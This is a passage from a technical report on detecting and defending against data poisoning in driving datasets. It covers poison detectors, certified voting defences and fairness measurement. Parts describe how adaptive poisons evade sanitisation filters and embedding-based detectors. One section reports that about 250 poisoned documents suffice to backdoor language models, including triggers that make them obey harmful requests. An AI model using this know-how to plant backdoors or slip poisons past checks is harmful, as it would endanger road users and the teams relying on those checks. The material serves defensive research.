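Training on the wrong labels for the trusted images destroys the connection the model had learned between normal images and their classes. It doesn't affect the connection between trigger and class, because no trusted image contains the trigger. The model then misclassifies most clean images but still predicts the labels of most poisoned ones, so the team flags every sample whose prediction matches its label. In practice, the team repeats the procedure several times, each time discarding the samples with the highest loss, so that poison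 makes up a growing share of what remains.

With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training found 94% to 100% of the poisoned images in nine attacks on GTSRB and flagged at most 2.6% of the clean images. It flagged 3.3% of the images when none were poisoned. With only 250 trusted images, it flagged as many as 21% of the clean images in CIFAR-10. It also assumes that the trigger has nothing in common with the normal features of the class, which an attacker can violate by designing a trigger that resembles those features.

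ASSET, by Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, uses a trusted set without labels. It alternates between two steps. One makes the model's outputs for trusted images as even as possible across the classes, and the other makes the outputs for suspect images as uneven as possible. Written as one problem, with $B$ for the trusted set, $D'$ for the suspect data and $L$ for the variance of the outputs across classes, the aim is

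$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} L\big(f_\theta(x)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x \in D'} L\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so for them the two steps roughly cancel. For poisoned images only the second step matters, and their $L$ ends up high. (If the suspect data has labels, the second step can use the ordinary prediction loss, which is faster.)

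This simple version fails when poison is rare, because a batch then contains hardly any of it. Pan and colleagues added an inner loop that picks out the most suspicious samples in each batch, and the second step uses only those. The inner loop does this with a small network that takes the embeddings of a normally trained model as input. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the share of poisoned samples found from 39% to 99.5%. To set the final threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a normal distribution to the rest and flags samples far outside it. This assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned.

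### How the methods compare

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET and older methods against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with 0.05% to 10% of the images poisoned. Methods that can use a trusted set were given one of 1,000 images. They also tested four attacks on models pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned, as many driving models are. The last column gives the computing time on one older graphics card, including time for the trial model if the method needs one.

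| Method | Poisons found | Clean images flagged | Poisons found when fine-tuning | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 49% | 32% | 30% | 32 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 52% | 3.6% | 47% | 31 minutes |
| Low loss early in training | 60% | 3.2% | 55% | 14 minutes |
| SPECTRE | 68% | 3.1% | 70% | 32 minutes |
| Confusion training | 84% | 5.0% | 64% | 105 minutes |
| ASSET | 96% | 1.5% | 97% | 60 minutes |

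Some methods miss certain attacks entirely, which the averages don't show. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, succeeded nearly 100% of the time with only 25 poisoned images, each altered with faint noise. ASSET found 92% of these images, and the other five methods in the table found none. Even high recall isn't always enough to stop an attack. When 2,500 images were poisoned with a simple patch, spectral signatures found 96% of them, but the 109 that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 48% of the time after retraining.

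ASSET needs a clean trusted set. One poisoned image among the set's 1,000 lowered the share of poisons it found from 99.5% to 85%, and ten lowered it to almost zero. The trusted images must also come from the right distribution. When Pan and colleagues used traffic signs as the trusted set for CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, ASSET flagged every clean image and no poisoned ones. With images from the right distribution, a trusted set of ten was enough.

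The older methods do worse in newer tests. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with eight existing ones on up to twelve attacks and three datasets of small photographs. The eight include FLARE (2025), which compares embeddings from several layers, and PSBD (2025), which measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are switched off at random. The table gives the average share of poisoned samples found.

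| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 41% | 53% | 33% |
| PSBD | 74% | 55% | 53% |
| Confusion training | 80% | 62% | 87% |
| SPECTRE, given the poisoned class and the number of poisons | 86% | 66% | 66% |
| SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Confusion training found no poisons in 6 of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset. Qi and colleagues had reported a 96% detection rate for one of these, an attack on CIFAR-10. The smaller trusted set that Yang and colleagues used, with 30 images per class, can't alone explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues still detected 93% with 250 images in total. The method's settings seem a more likely reason. Pan and colleagues observed that confusion training is very sensitive to them, and a team can't tune them to an attack it doesn't know about.

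SCR itself extends the idea behind spectral signatures. It trains a model on the suspect data and then tries to rebuild each sample's embedding $h$ as a weighted average of trusted embeddings $h_j$ from the same class:

$$r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

SCR chooses the weights $\alpha_j$ separately for each sample to make the remainder $r$ small. It then looks for a direction that many remainders in a class share. In the second ten-point example, with trusted points at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, the best average for a poison at $(0.5,0)$ is $(0,0)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0.5,0)$. The clean points leave no remainder, so SCR would catch the poisons that spectral signatures miss.

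These are the best results so far, but they come from the method's own developers and depend on a step that may not suit driving data. SCR assumes that the attacker targets a single class, so it inspects only classes whose shared shift is unusually large compared with the other classes. Without this step, it flagged 47% to 63% of the clean images. A pedestrian detector may have only one or two classes, which leaves little to compare. Even with the step, precision can be modest. When 1% of CIFAR-10 images carried a simple patch, SCR flagged 491 of the 500 poisoned images and about 505 clean ones.

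Yang and colleagues didn't test ASSET, activation clustering or the original spectral signatures. *RPP* (2026) takes a different approach, using a detector with a mathematical guarantee. It reports that the detector maintains its performance when some classes are much rarer than others, as they are in driving data.

### From single images to street scenes

A street scene may contain thirty cars and two pedestrians, and an embedding of the whole frame mixes them all. But attackers usually change individual objects, so *DETOUR* (2026) defines poisoning of object detectors by the boxes and classes of objects rather than an image label. To apply the methods above, a team can crop every labelled object, compute an embedding for each crop and compare crops with the same label. The traffic signs in LISA and GTSRB are crops of this kind, which makes them the most relevant tests for driving.

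The crop needs a margin, because the trigger may be next to the object. Some triggers are further away, as in the BadDet variant that affects every object in the image, so the team should also compare embeddings of whole frames. Comparing embeddings can also miss poisons that only shrink or move a box. Their class label is still "car", so classifying them correctly doesn't require the model to represent them differently from other cars, although the part of the network that predicts box size might do so.

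Deleted boxes are the most serious problem. If the attacker removes the box around every pedestrian with a yellow square, there is no labelled crop to score. The team could treat unlabelled areas as a "background" class and search it for pedestrians. But if 500 deleted pedestrians were hidden among ten million background crops, their mean would have to lie about 346 standard deviations from that of the clean crops for the formula of Tran and colleagues to guarantee separation.

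A detector that has never trained on the suspect data can narrow the search by finding people without a box. If it finds 3,000, and the attacker deleted the boxes of 500 of them, the required distance falls to 6 standard deviations. The trial model's embeddings then show which of these candidates have something in common.

These methods can mistake rare road users for poison. Wheelchair users, for example, form a small, distinct cluster within the class "pedestrian", much as poisoned samples would. If a team retrains without that cluster, as in activation clustering, the new model may classify the wheelchair users as cyclists, which makes them look mislabelled. SCR has a similar weakness when its trusted set contains no wheelchair users. No average of people on foot will reproduce a wheelchair user, and the remainders will probably point in a shared direction.

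For point clouds, the embeddings need to come from a network trained on LiDAR scans and be computed from the points inside each bounding box. Nearest-neighbour filtering seems the natural choice for finding Zhang and colleagues' fake vehicles, which look like scenery but have car-like embeddings. A team would search for unlabelled clusters of points whose nearest neighbours in embedding space are mostly labelled cars.

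Trajectories pose a different problem because the model predicts a path instead of a class. A team would have to either group similar manoeuvres and compare the embeddings within each group, or rank the samples by early loss, which doesn't require classes. Pan and colleagues leave testing ASSET on data other than images and text to future work, and the other tests described here don't cover LiDAR scans or trajectories either.

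### Tests for a finished detector

Several defences for object detectors examine new images or the finished model rather than the training data. Chan, Dong and colleagues proposed one such defence, Detector Cleanse, alongside BadDet in 2022. For each object the detector reports, Detector Cleanse blends pieces of clean images into the box and runs the detector again. The predicted class of a normal object becomes less certain, while a trigger tends to produce the same class every time. Detector Cleanse tests only reported objects, so it has nothing to test when a trigger makes the detector miss a person.

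TRACE (2025) changes the background and foreground of an image and measures how much the detector's confidence varies. When the background changes, confidence varies less for objects affected by a trigger than for normal objects. TRACE needs only the detector's outputs, not its internal parameters. ODPure (2026) also needs only the outputs, and it tries to neutralise the trigger in each incoming image without using any training data.

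A team could run Detector Cleanse or TRACE over its training images with a trial detector, but both are meant to check images that arrive at a detector already in use. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a method for testing whether a given detector contains a backdoor. The method requires the detector, some clean images and a count of the objects per class in the training data. A positive result would give a team reason to search its training data, but would not show which images are poisoned.

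### The cost of a trial model

The computing times in the table above are for 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. A million camera frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contain about 40,000 times as many pixels. If the time grew in proportion, training the trial model would take about 20,000 hours on the same card, and confusion training about 70,000. Newer hardware and fewer passes through the data would reduce these times considerably, but both steps would still take far longer than comparing hashes or counting LiDAR points.

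Using crops would take much less time. With ten crops per frame, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a trial model would take about 100 hours, ASSET 200 and confusion training 350. A 12-pixel square on a pedestrian 102 pixels tall would shrink to about 4 pixels, which may still be enough, since Tran and colleagues planted and found single-pixel backdoors. The team would have to repeat part of this work whenever new data arrives from the fleet.

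## Why carefully crafted poisons can pass these checks

Many published poisons are easy to filter out because their designers weren't trying to evade filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that none of the existing attacks they tried could evade the anomaly detectors in their study. They then designed three adaptive attacks that all evaded the detectors.

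### Staying inside the threshold

In these experiments, the defender trains a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Before training, a filter removes the 5% of each class that looks most anomalous. Koh and colleagues tried five filters. Two score points by their distance from the average of their class, one by distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, one by training loss, and one by how far they lie outside the main directions in which the data varies. The attacker knows the clean data, the test data and the defender's procedure, and adds poisons equal to 3% of the clean data.

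| Dataset | Test error before | Test error after poisoning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam or not) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs or fish) | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones or sevens) | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

Some of the filters score a point based on the points near it, and an attacker can add those nearby points. If six poisoned points lie almost on top of one another, the distance from each to its fifth-nearest neighbour is close to zero, however far the group is from the clean data. The loss filter has a similar weakness, because fitting a tight group of points lowers the total loss more than fitting a single stray point.

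A filter based on distance from the average is harder to fool, but it limits each point separately and not their combined effect. Suppose it accepts every point within a distance $r$ of the class average, and the poisons equal a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean points. Even if all of them sit at the edge on the same side, they move the average by only

$$\frac{\varepsilon r}{1+\varepsilon},$$

or about 3% of $r$ when $\varepsilon$ is 3%. The filter hardly changes, so it accepts nearly all the poisons, and together they push the classifier's boundary in one direction.

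These were small linear models, and a carmaker would notice test error rising from 3% to 24%, so the result is better evidence about filters than about realistic attacks on cars. The result also depends on the dataset. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the two distance filters protect MNIST-1-7 against small amounts of poison, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) investigates why some datasets resist this kind of attack. It isn't clear which of the four datasets a driving archive would resemble.

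### Blending in with clean embeddings

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE can all fail when poisoned and clean samples have similar embeddings, as the ten-point example in the previous section showed for spectral signatures. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind confusion training, shows that an attacker can make the embeddings similar without any control over the training. It explains that poisons normally stand out because, in an ordinary attack, the trigger always comes with the attacker's label, so the model learns a very strong signal for the trigger and ignores the rest of the image.

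Their adaptive attacks make the trigger a less reliable clue. Some training images contain the trigger but keep their correct label, so the model has to take the rest of the image into account, and the embedding becomes a mixture of both. The triggers in the training data are also fainter and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, which keeps the poisons from forming a tight cluster. (The poisoned driving logs of Chen and colleagues also pair some triggers with normal driving, but for a different reason.)

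The table shows the share of poisons that each filter removed when CIFAR-10 contained 150 images with the attacker's label.

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary clean-label attack | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |

After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the ordinary patch worked on 1% of test images and the adaptive patch on 95%.

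Hiding the poisons weakens the attack. Without any correctly labelled trigger images, the blended attack succeeded 89% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 67% of the poisons. With 150 such images, the attack succeeded 77% of the time and SPECTRE removed 7% of the poisons. With 450, the attack succeeded 57% of the time and SPECTRE removed none. The attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

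Qi and colleagues still found some difference between poisoned and clean embeddings when they used the true answers about which samples were poisoned to find the best boundary. A better detector might therefore find that difference. Confusion training, which doesn't rely on clusters, and SCR are candidates, but both methods are public, so an attacker can design poisons to evade them too.

### Correct labels and an ordinary appearance

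According to Abbasi and colleagues, label checks miss clean-label poisons, which attackers make with small perturbations or generated images. These changes can make the object's normal features less useful to the model, which then relies more on the trigger.

Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, are less effective than dirty-label attacks, which mislabel them, for the same number of poisons. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds on CIFAR-10. The poisoned models classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly. With 1.5% of the training images poisoned, accuracy on images with the trigger fell to 20% and 50% in two dirty-label attacks, but only to 76% in a clean-label attack. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 13% and 11% in the dirty-label attacks and 42% in the clean-label one.

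Other checks can still catch a poison whose label is correct. SPECTRE removed all the ordinary clean-label poisons in the table above, but it found none of the 25 Narcissus images in the tests by Pan and colleagues. Detection seems to depend more on how the poison affects the embedding than on whether its label is correct.

Attackers can also evade checks that look for a repeated trigger by varying it. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that create a different trigger for every image, and others that warp the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. A reviewer who sorts suspicious patches by similarity would not find a group of identical ones, such as yellow squares.

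### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that weak filters are only part of the problem, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct and the pictures looked fairly realistic, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. Some natural features in ImageNet have the same effect. For example, adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a model predict "tennis ball".

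Suppose road crews in one region fix a yellow lamp to most of their roadworks signs. A model trained there may learn that a yellow lamp means roadworks, and a lamp hung on a stop sign might then cause a car to drive through. Now suppose that the crews don't use lamps, and an attacker hangs them on roadworks signs along the routes of the recording cars. The two datasets, $D_1$ and $D_2$, could contain the same images with the same correct labels. For any detector $T$ that examines only the dataset,

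$$D_1 = D_2 \;\Rightarrow\; T(D_1) = T(D_2),$$

so a detector that flags the attacker's lamps also flags the road crews' lamps. If the datasets are merely similar, a detector can do better, but only as far as they differ.

A team must first suspect the lamps, but it can then settle the question with information from outside the dataset. It could ask the road authority, or count lamps in trusted recordings of the same region. It may not need to know who hung the lamps, because a car should stop at a stop sign with a lamp in either case. Adding correctly labelled pictures of such stop signs to the training data should weaken the association, whereas deleting the lamp pictures would remove real roadworks signs if the lamps are genuine.

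The argument is weaker against dirty-label poisons because defenders of driving data can rely on some assumptions. If the attacker gives an octagonal stop sign with a lamp the label "roadworks", the label contradicts the sign's shape, and a detector trained on other data can find the conflict.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well a model does on average on examples with that feature when its training data includes $k$ others like them. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

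$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The trigger has no effect on the model when there are no poisons and controls its output when there are enough, so a successful backdoor must be strong at some point, where adding poisons increases the trigger's effect. The researchers estimated these gains, removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retrained the model. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85% in all eight settings, compared with between 11% and 83% after activation clustering. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier method, did about as well in seven of the eight settings.

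The new method required training 100,000 models for each experiment, which is infeasible for a driving archive. Its assumption is also risky for rare road users. The paper's example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, because each additional picture quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. Pictures of wheelchair users could have the same effect on a pedestrian detector and so receive high scores.

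### How few samples are enough

The driving attacks described earlier don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned samples matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects for language models. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

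The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and didn't work with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples also had little effect on the attack's success.

This is likely because the clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model learned from the poisons. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They didn't test whether it would survive the safety training that usually follows. Their backdoors were simple, and a more complex behaviour might need more poisoned samples.

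A search of research preprints in December 2026 found no equivalent test on driving models. Results from related models don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the dataset. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a robot-control model that needed only 5 poisoned demonstrations, but the dataset had just 500. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that worked poorly on a vision-language model at a poisoning rate of 1% became reliable at about 5%. Either the larger share or the larger number of poisoned samples could explain that improvement.

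Researchers could test this directly by adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned frames to driving datasets of 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 frames and training the same model on each. If 250 frames were enough for the attack to work at every size, screening large datasets would be much harder. In an archive of a million frames with 250 poisoned, a poison detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of only 2.2%.

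### Trusted data and unlike detectors

The filters that Koh and colleagues attacked were fitted to the poisoned dataset itself. Comparing each sample with a trusted reference set would stop poisons from counting as one another's neighbours, but it wouldn't necessarily stop poisons that stay just inside a distance threshold. In one version of the attack, Koh and colleagues kept the poisons within distance limits calculated from clean data alone, and that version was only a few percentage points less effective on the Enron data. Distance filters fitted to trusted data would presumably have let those poisons through too.

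Combining detectors means an attacker must meet more conditions at once, but this helps the defender only if the detectors measure different things. At 1% poison, the error on the Dogfish dataset reached 5% with all the filters, and 8% without the one that measures distance along the line between the two class averages. Removing the nearest-neighbour filter, or the one based on the main directions of variation, made no difference, because tightly grouped poisons got past both.

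Driving data allows checks that differ more from each other than these do, such as verifying file signatures and comparing camera with LiDAR data. A real object at the roadside passes both, so the team would need to notice that it appears unusually often with one label or on one route. Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences and want researchers to test them against attackers who know about the defences. Keeping the reference images and thresholds secret may help, but an insider could reveal them, so a team shouldn't depend on secrecy.

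Another approach is to limit the damage from undetected poisons. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several training methods that do this, such as adding random noise or limiting how much any one sample can change the model. Some methods of this kind come with a mathematical guarantee.

### Voting with a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, guarantee that a classifier's answer won't change if an attacker adds or removes up to a certain number of training samples. The method has three steps:

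1. Assign every training sample to one of $k$ groups with a hash of its contents, so that adding one sample never moves another to a different group.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let all $k$ models classify a new image, and give the answer with the most votes.

An added or deleted sample affects only one group and so changes at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer therefore stays the same for up to

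$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 38 of 50 models answer "stop", 9 answer "speed limit" and 3 answer something else. The bound is 14, so no 14 insertions or deletions could change the answer. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee covers 7 altered images. It doesn't matter what the poisons look like or how much the attacker knows.

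The bound cannot exceed $k/2$, so strong guarantees need many groups. But more groups leave less data for each model, which makes the models less accurate and their votes more divided. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions the vote could withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
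| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 56% | 4 |

Twenty insertions are 0.05% of the traffic-sign data, far fewer than the 150 mislabelled images in Qi's adaptive attacks. A larger attack might still fail, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. An accuracy of 89% is also too low for a car, and the car would have to run 50 models on every sign.

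A second version of the method assumes that the attacker can change only labels. All the models share features learned from the full set of images without labels, and each model uses the labels of its own group. With 400 groups, accuracy on the traffic signs was 96%, and for half of the test images the vote withstood 176 changed labels. This version would suit a carmaker that trusts its own recordings but not the contractor who labels them.

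Later work improves the first version without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each sample to train several models. Better voting schemes may not add much more. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting among models trained on separate groups of data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns from as little data as possible.

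The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not work on models trained on clean data. The yellow lamp fails this condition if road crews really use it, because most of the 50 models would learn the association from genuine pictures and vote for the same wrong answer.

### From traffic signs to street scenes

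Driving archives also cause a problem for voting because their frames aren't independent. A single roadside object may appear in hundreds of consecutive frames, and hashing each frame would scatter them across all 50 groups. A team could instead assign whole drives to groups, so that the bound counts poisoned drives rather than frames, but the team would need reliable records of which frames belong to which drive. The models also couldn't all start from the same pretrained network unless the team trusted it, because a backdoor in that network could change every vote.

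The models would recognize rare road users poorly. If an archive with a dozen pictures of wheelchair users is split into 50 groups, with one model trained on each, at least 38 of the models train on none of those pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that many features a model needs appear in only a few examples, which is why this kind of guarantee lowers accuracy.

Object detection doesn't fit the voting scheme directly. A detector returns a list of boxes, and the lists from 50 detectors differ in length and position, so it isn't obvious which boxes vote for the same object. A search of preprints found no published guarantee of this kind for object detectors. One could instead use each detector's output to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian in a particular part of the image. If the answer is yes for 42 detectors and no for 8, the bound is at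 least 16, so an attacker needs at least 17 insertions or deletions to change the majority answer to no. This guarantee doesn't cover the exact size and position of the box, which are numbers rather than classes. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends guarantees to predicted numbers, so it might help with size and position.

For models that learn to act from recorded logs, *COPA* (2022) combines several trained agents in a similar way. It guarantees that, under a limited amount of poisoning, the chosen action stays the same and the total reward stays above a lower limit. That is closer to the swerving attack by Chen and colleagues, though the guarantee still depends on how many logs the attacker can change.

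In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) train a single model instead of splitting the data. For each of the model's parameters, they calculate the lowest and highest value that a limited attacker could have produced. They update these ranges at every training step, then work out the worst behaviour of any model within them. Their test data includes an autonomous-driving dataset. The ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation assumes the worst poisons for each parameter separately, and no single set of poisons is likely to be the worst for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that mixed-integer programming, a method for solving optimisation problems exactly, could give tighter results, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses this approach.

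## Measuring fairness in the dataset before training

Removing every poisoned sample still leaves gaps in the data, as in the earlier example where only a dozen of 100,000 images show a wheelchair user. To find such gaps, a team has to sort the people in its data into groups and compare how often each group appears, how well annotators labelled it and how often a model fails to detect its members.

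### Which groups and conditions to compare

Some groups look or move differently from the average pedestrian. Children and short adults cover fewer pixels than taller adults at the same distance. Wheelchair users sit low and have an unusual outline. DREDF (2022), a US disability rights organisation, cites anecdotal evidence that detectors struggle with disabled people who don't move as expected, and mentions a woman who pushes herself backward in her wheelchair with her feet. Cyclists move faster than pedestrians and often share the car's lane.

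A pedestrian's skin tone can affect their contrast with the background, and human drivers already discriminate by skin tone. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites US research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer at crossings than white pedestrians.

Official vehicle tests use standardised dummies, so they don't cover this variety. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a car to react to the dummies but not to people with different clothing and appearance.

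Region, light and weather affect everybody, but not always equally, so a team also has to count combinations such as children at night. Combining attributes quickly shrinks these counts. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians in widely used driving datasets. Only 591 were children, and 68 of those were in the night-time images from European cities.

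### Finding out who is in the picture

Driving datasets rarely record these attributes. KITTI, Waymo and Cityscapes, for example, don't distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. A team has to add the information itself, and each method of adding it introduces different errors.

| Attribute | Where it can come from | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | Annotators' judgement | Short adults and tall teenagers |
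| Skin tone | Annotators' judgement | Small, dark or blurred images |
| Body size | Height of the LiDAR points | Too few points at long range; hidden legs |
| Mobility aid | Annotators or a trained detector | Thin canes; aids hidden by a coat or a car |
| Cyclist | Existing class labels | Datasets differ on whether the box includes the bicycle |
| Region and light | Location and time of recording | Street lighting, dusk |
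| Rain | Annotators or weather records | Drizzle; a wet road after the rain has stopped |

Two annotators judged age and gender separately for Li and colleagues, and a third person settled disagreements. To measure how reliable such labels are, researchers use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of people on whom the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. The correction matters for rare groups. If 3% of pedestrians are children, two annotators who each label a random 3% as children will agree 94% of the time. For age, kappa was between 0.83 and 0.93, which is conventionally "almost perfect". But with 3% children, a kappa of 0.83 still means that the annotators disagree about roughly 1% of all pedestrians, or one person for every three children.

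Skin tone is harder to label. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter and darker skin, using a six-type scale for predicting how easily skin burns in the sun. On small images, even the same annotator gave inconsistent answers on different occasions. They therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, and accepted a label when two of three crowd workers agreed. With the 1,200-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, an adult has to be within about 13 m to fill such a box. The skin-tone labels therefore provide little information about people further away, for whom a car has more time to brake.

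Detectors can find some mobility aids automatically. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) trained and tested seven detectors on over 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. The best average precision was 72% for people propelling their own wheelchairs but 14% for cane users, whom the detectors often confused with pedestrians without an aid. This confusion is a bigger problem for counting cane users than for braking, because the car has still detected a pedestrian. The conditions were also easy, since graduate students played all the roles in one car park on one day. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) found that models which sort wheelchairs by type do well on clear photographs but worse under strong blur.

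As with poison detectors, false alarms outnumber correct detections when a group is very rare. A tagger that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 images as showing wheelchair users returns about 1,000 false alarms along with the dozen correct images. A person can check these in a day, so the tagger is useful for finding candidates, but the number of images it flags is not a reliable count of the group.

Wrong attributes usually make a gap look smaller. Let $a$ be the share of people labelled "child" who really are children, and $b$ the share of those labelled "adult" who really are adults. If the mistakes are unrelated to whether a detector finds the person, then

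$$\text{measured gap} = (a + b - 1) \times \text{true gap}.$$

Suppose annotators recognise all 800 children in a dataset but also label 1% of its 10,000 adults as children. Then $a$ is 800 out of 900, or 89%, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.9.

### Privacy

Annotators record how someone looks, which may not be how that person would describe themselves, and they can't see that someone is deaf. The labels are also sensitive, and EU law gives extra protection to data about health and ethnic origin. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), the main indoor dataset of people with mobility aids uses depth images to protect privacy. Ahmed and colleagues blurred the faces in their dataset, and Liu and colleagues filmed only volunteers who had consented.

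Each method has a drawback, since depth images do not show skin tone and volunteers may not behave like people in traffic. A team can often record a less personal attribute, such as height measured by LiDAR rather than age. It can also store the attributes separately from the images and publish only totals, although a total of one or two people in a small town may still identify somebody.

### Representation

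The simplest measurement compares a group's share of the dataset with its share of a target population:

$$R_g = \frac{n_g / n}{q_g}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people from group $g$ in the data, $n$ is the total number of people, and $q_g$ is the group's share of the target population. If $R$ is 1, the group's share of the people in the data matches its share of the target population. In a dataset with 800 children and 10,000 adults, children make up 7.4% of the people. If they are 15% of pedestrians where the car will drive, $R$ is 0.49.

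The result depends heavily on the target population, so the team has to state which one it used. A national census is a poor choice for a delivery van that works near schools. Counts of road users within the operational design domain would be better, but even these can mislead if people avoid certain streets because they are dangerous or have no ramps. Matching the population's shares may also leave too few examples of small groups. If wheelchair users are 0.2% of pedestrians, a representative set of 10,000 pedestrians contains only 20, so a team needs a minimum number for each group as well as a ratio.

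A fairness measurement should count people rather than bounding boxes. One child who waits at a traffic light for 20 seconds produces 200 boxes at ten frames per second. *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz) classifies 2.3% of nuScenes as stop-and-go scenes in which almost nothing changes between frames.

Distance can reveal a gap that the totals hide. Diviš and colleagues calculated how far a car travels while braking from 130 km/h, or about 36 m/s, at 7 m/s²:

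$$s = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{36^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 93\ \text{m}$$

They then looked for labelled pedestrians beyond that distance in six public datasets. Four had none, nuScenes had 6 and Lyft's dataset had 55. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, but people do get out of broken-down cars. The calculated distance is a low estimate, since it assumes a dry road and no reaction time. Some of the gap comes from the sensors, as Waymo's LiDAR data stops at 75 m.

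### Label quality

A group can be well represented in the images and still be missing from the labels. To check this, a team has people carefully re-annotate a sample of frames and compares the result with the original labels. For each group, the missing-label rate is

$$L_g = \frac{u_g}{N_g},$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people from the group whom the re-annotation found and $u_g$ is how many of them had no original label.

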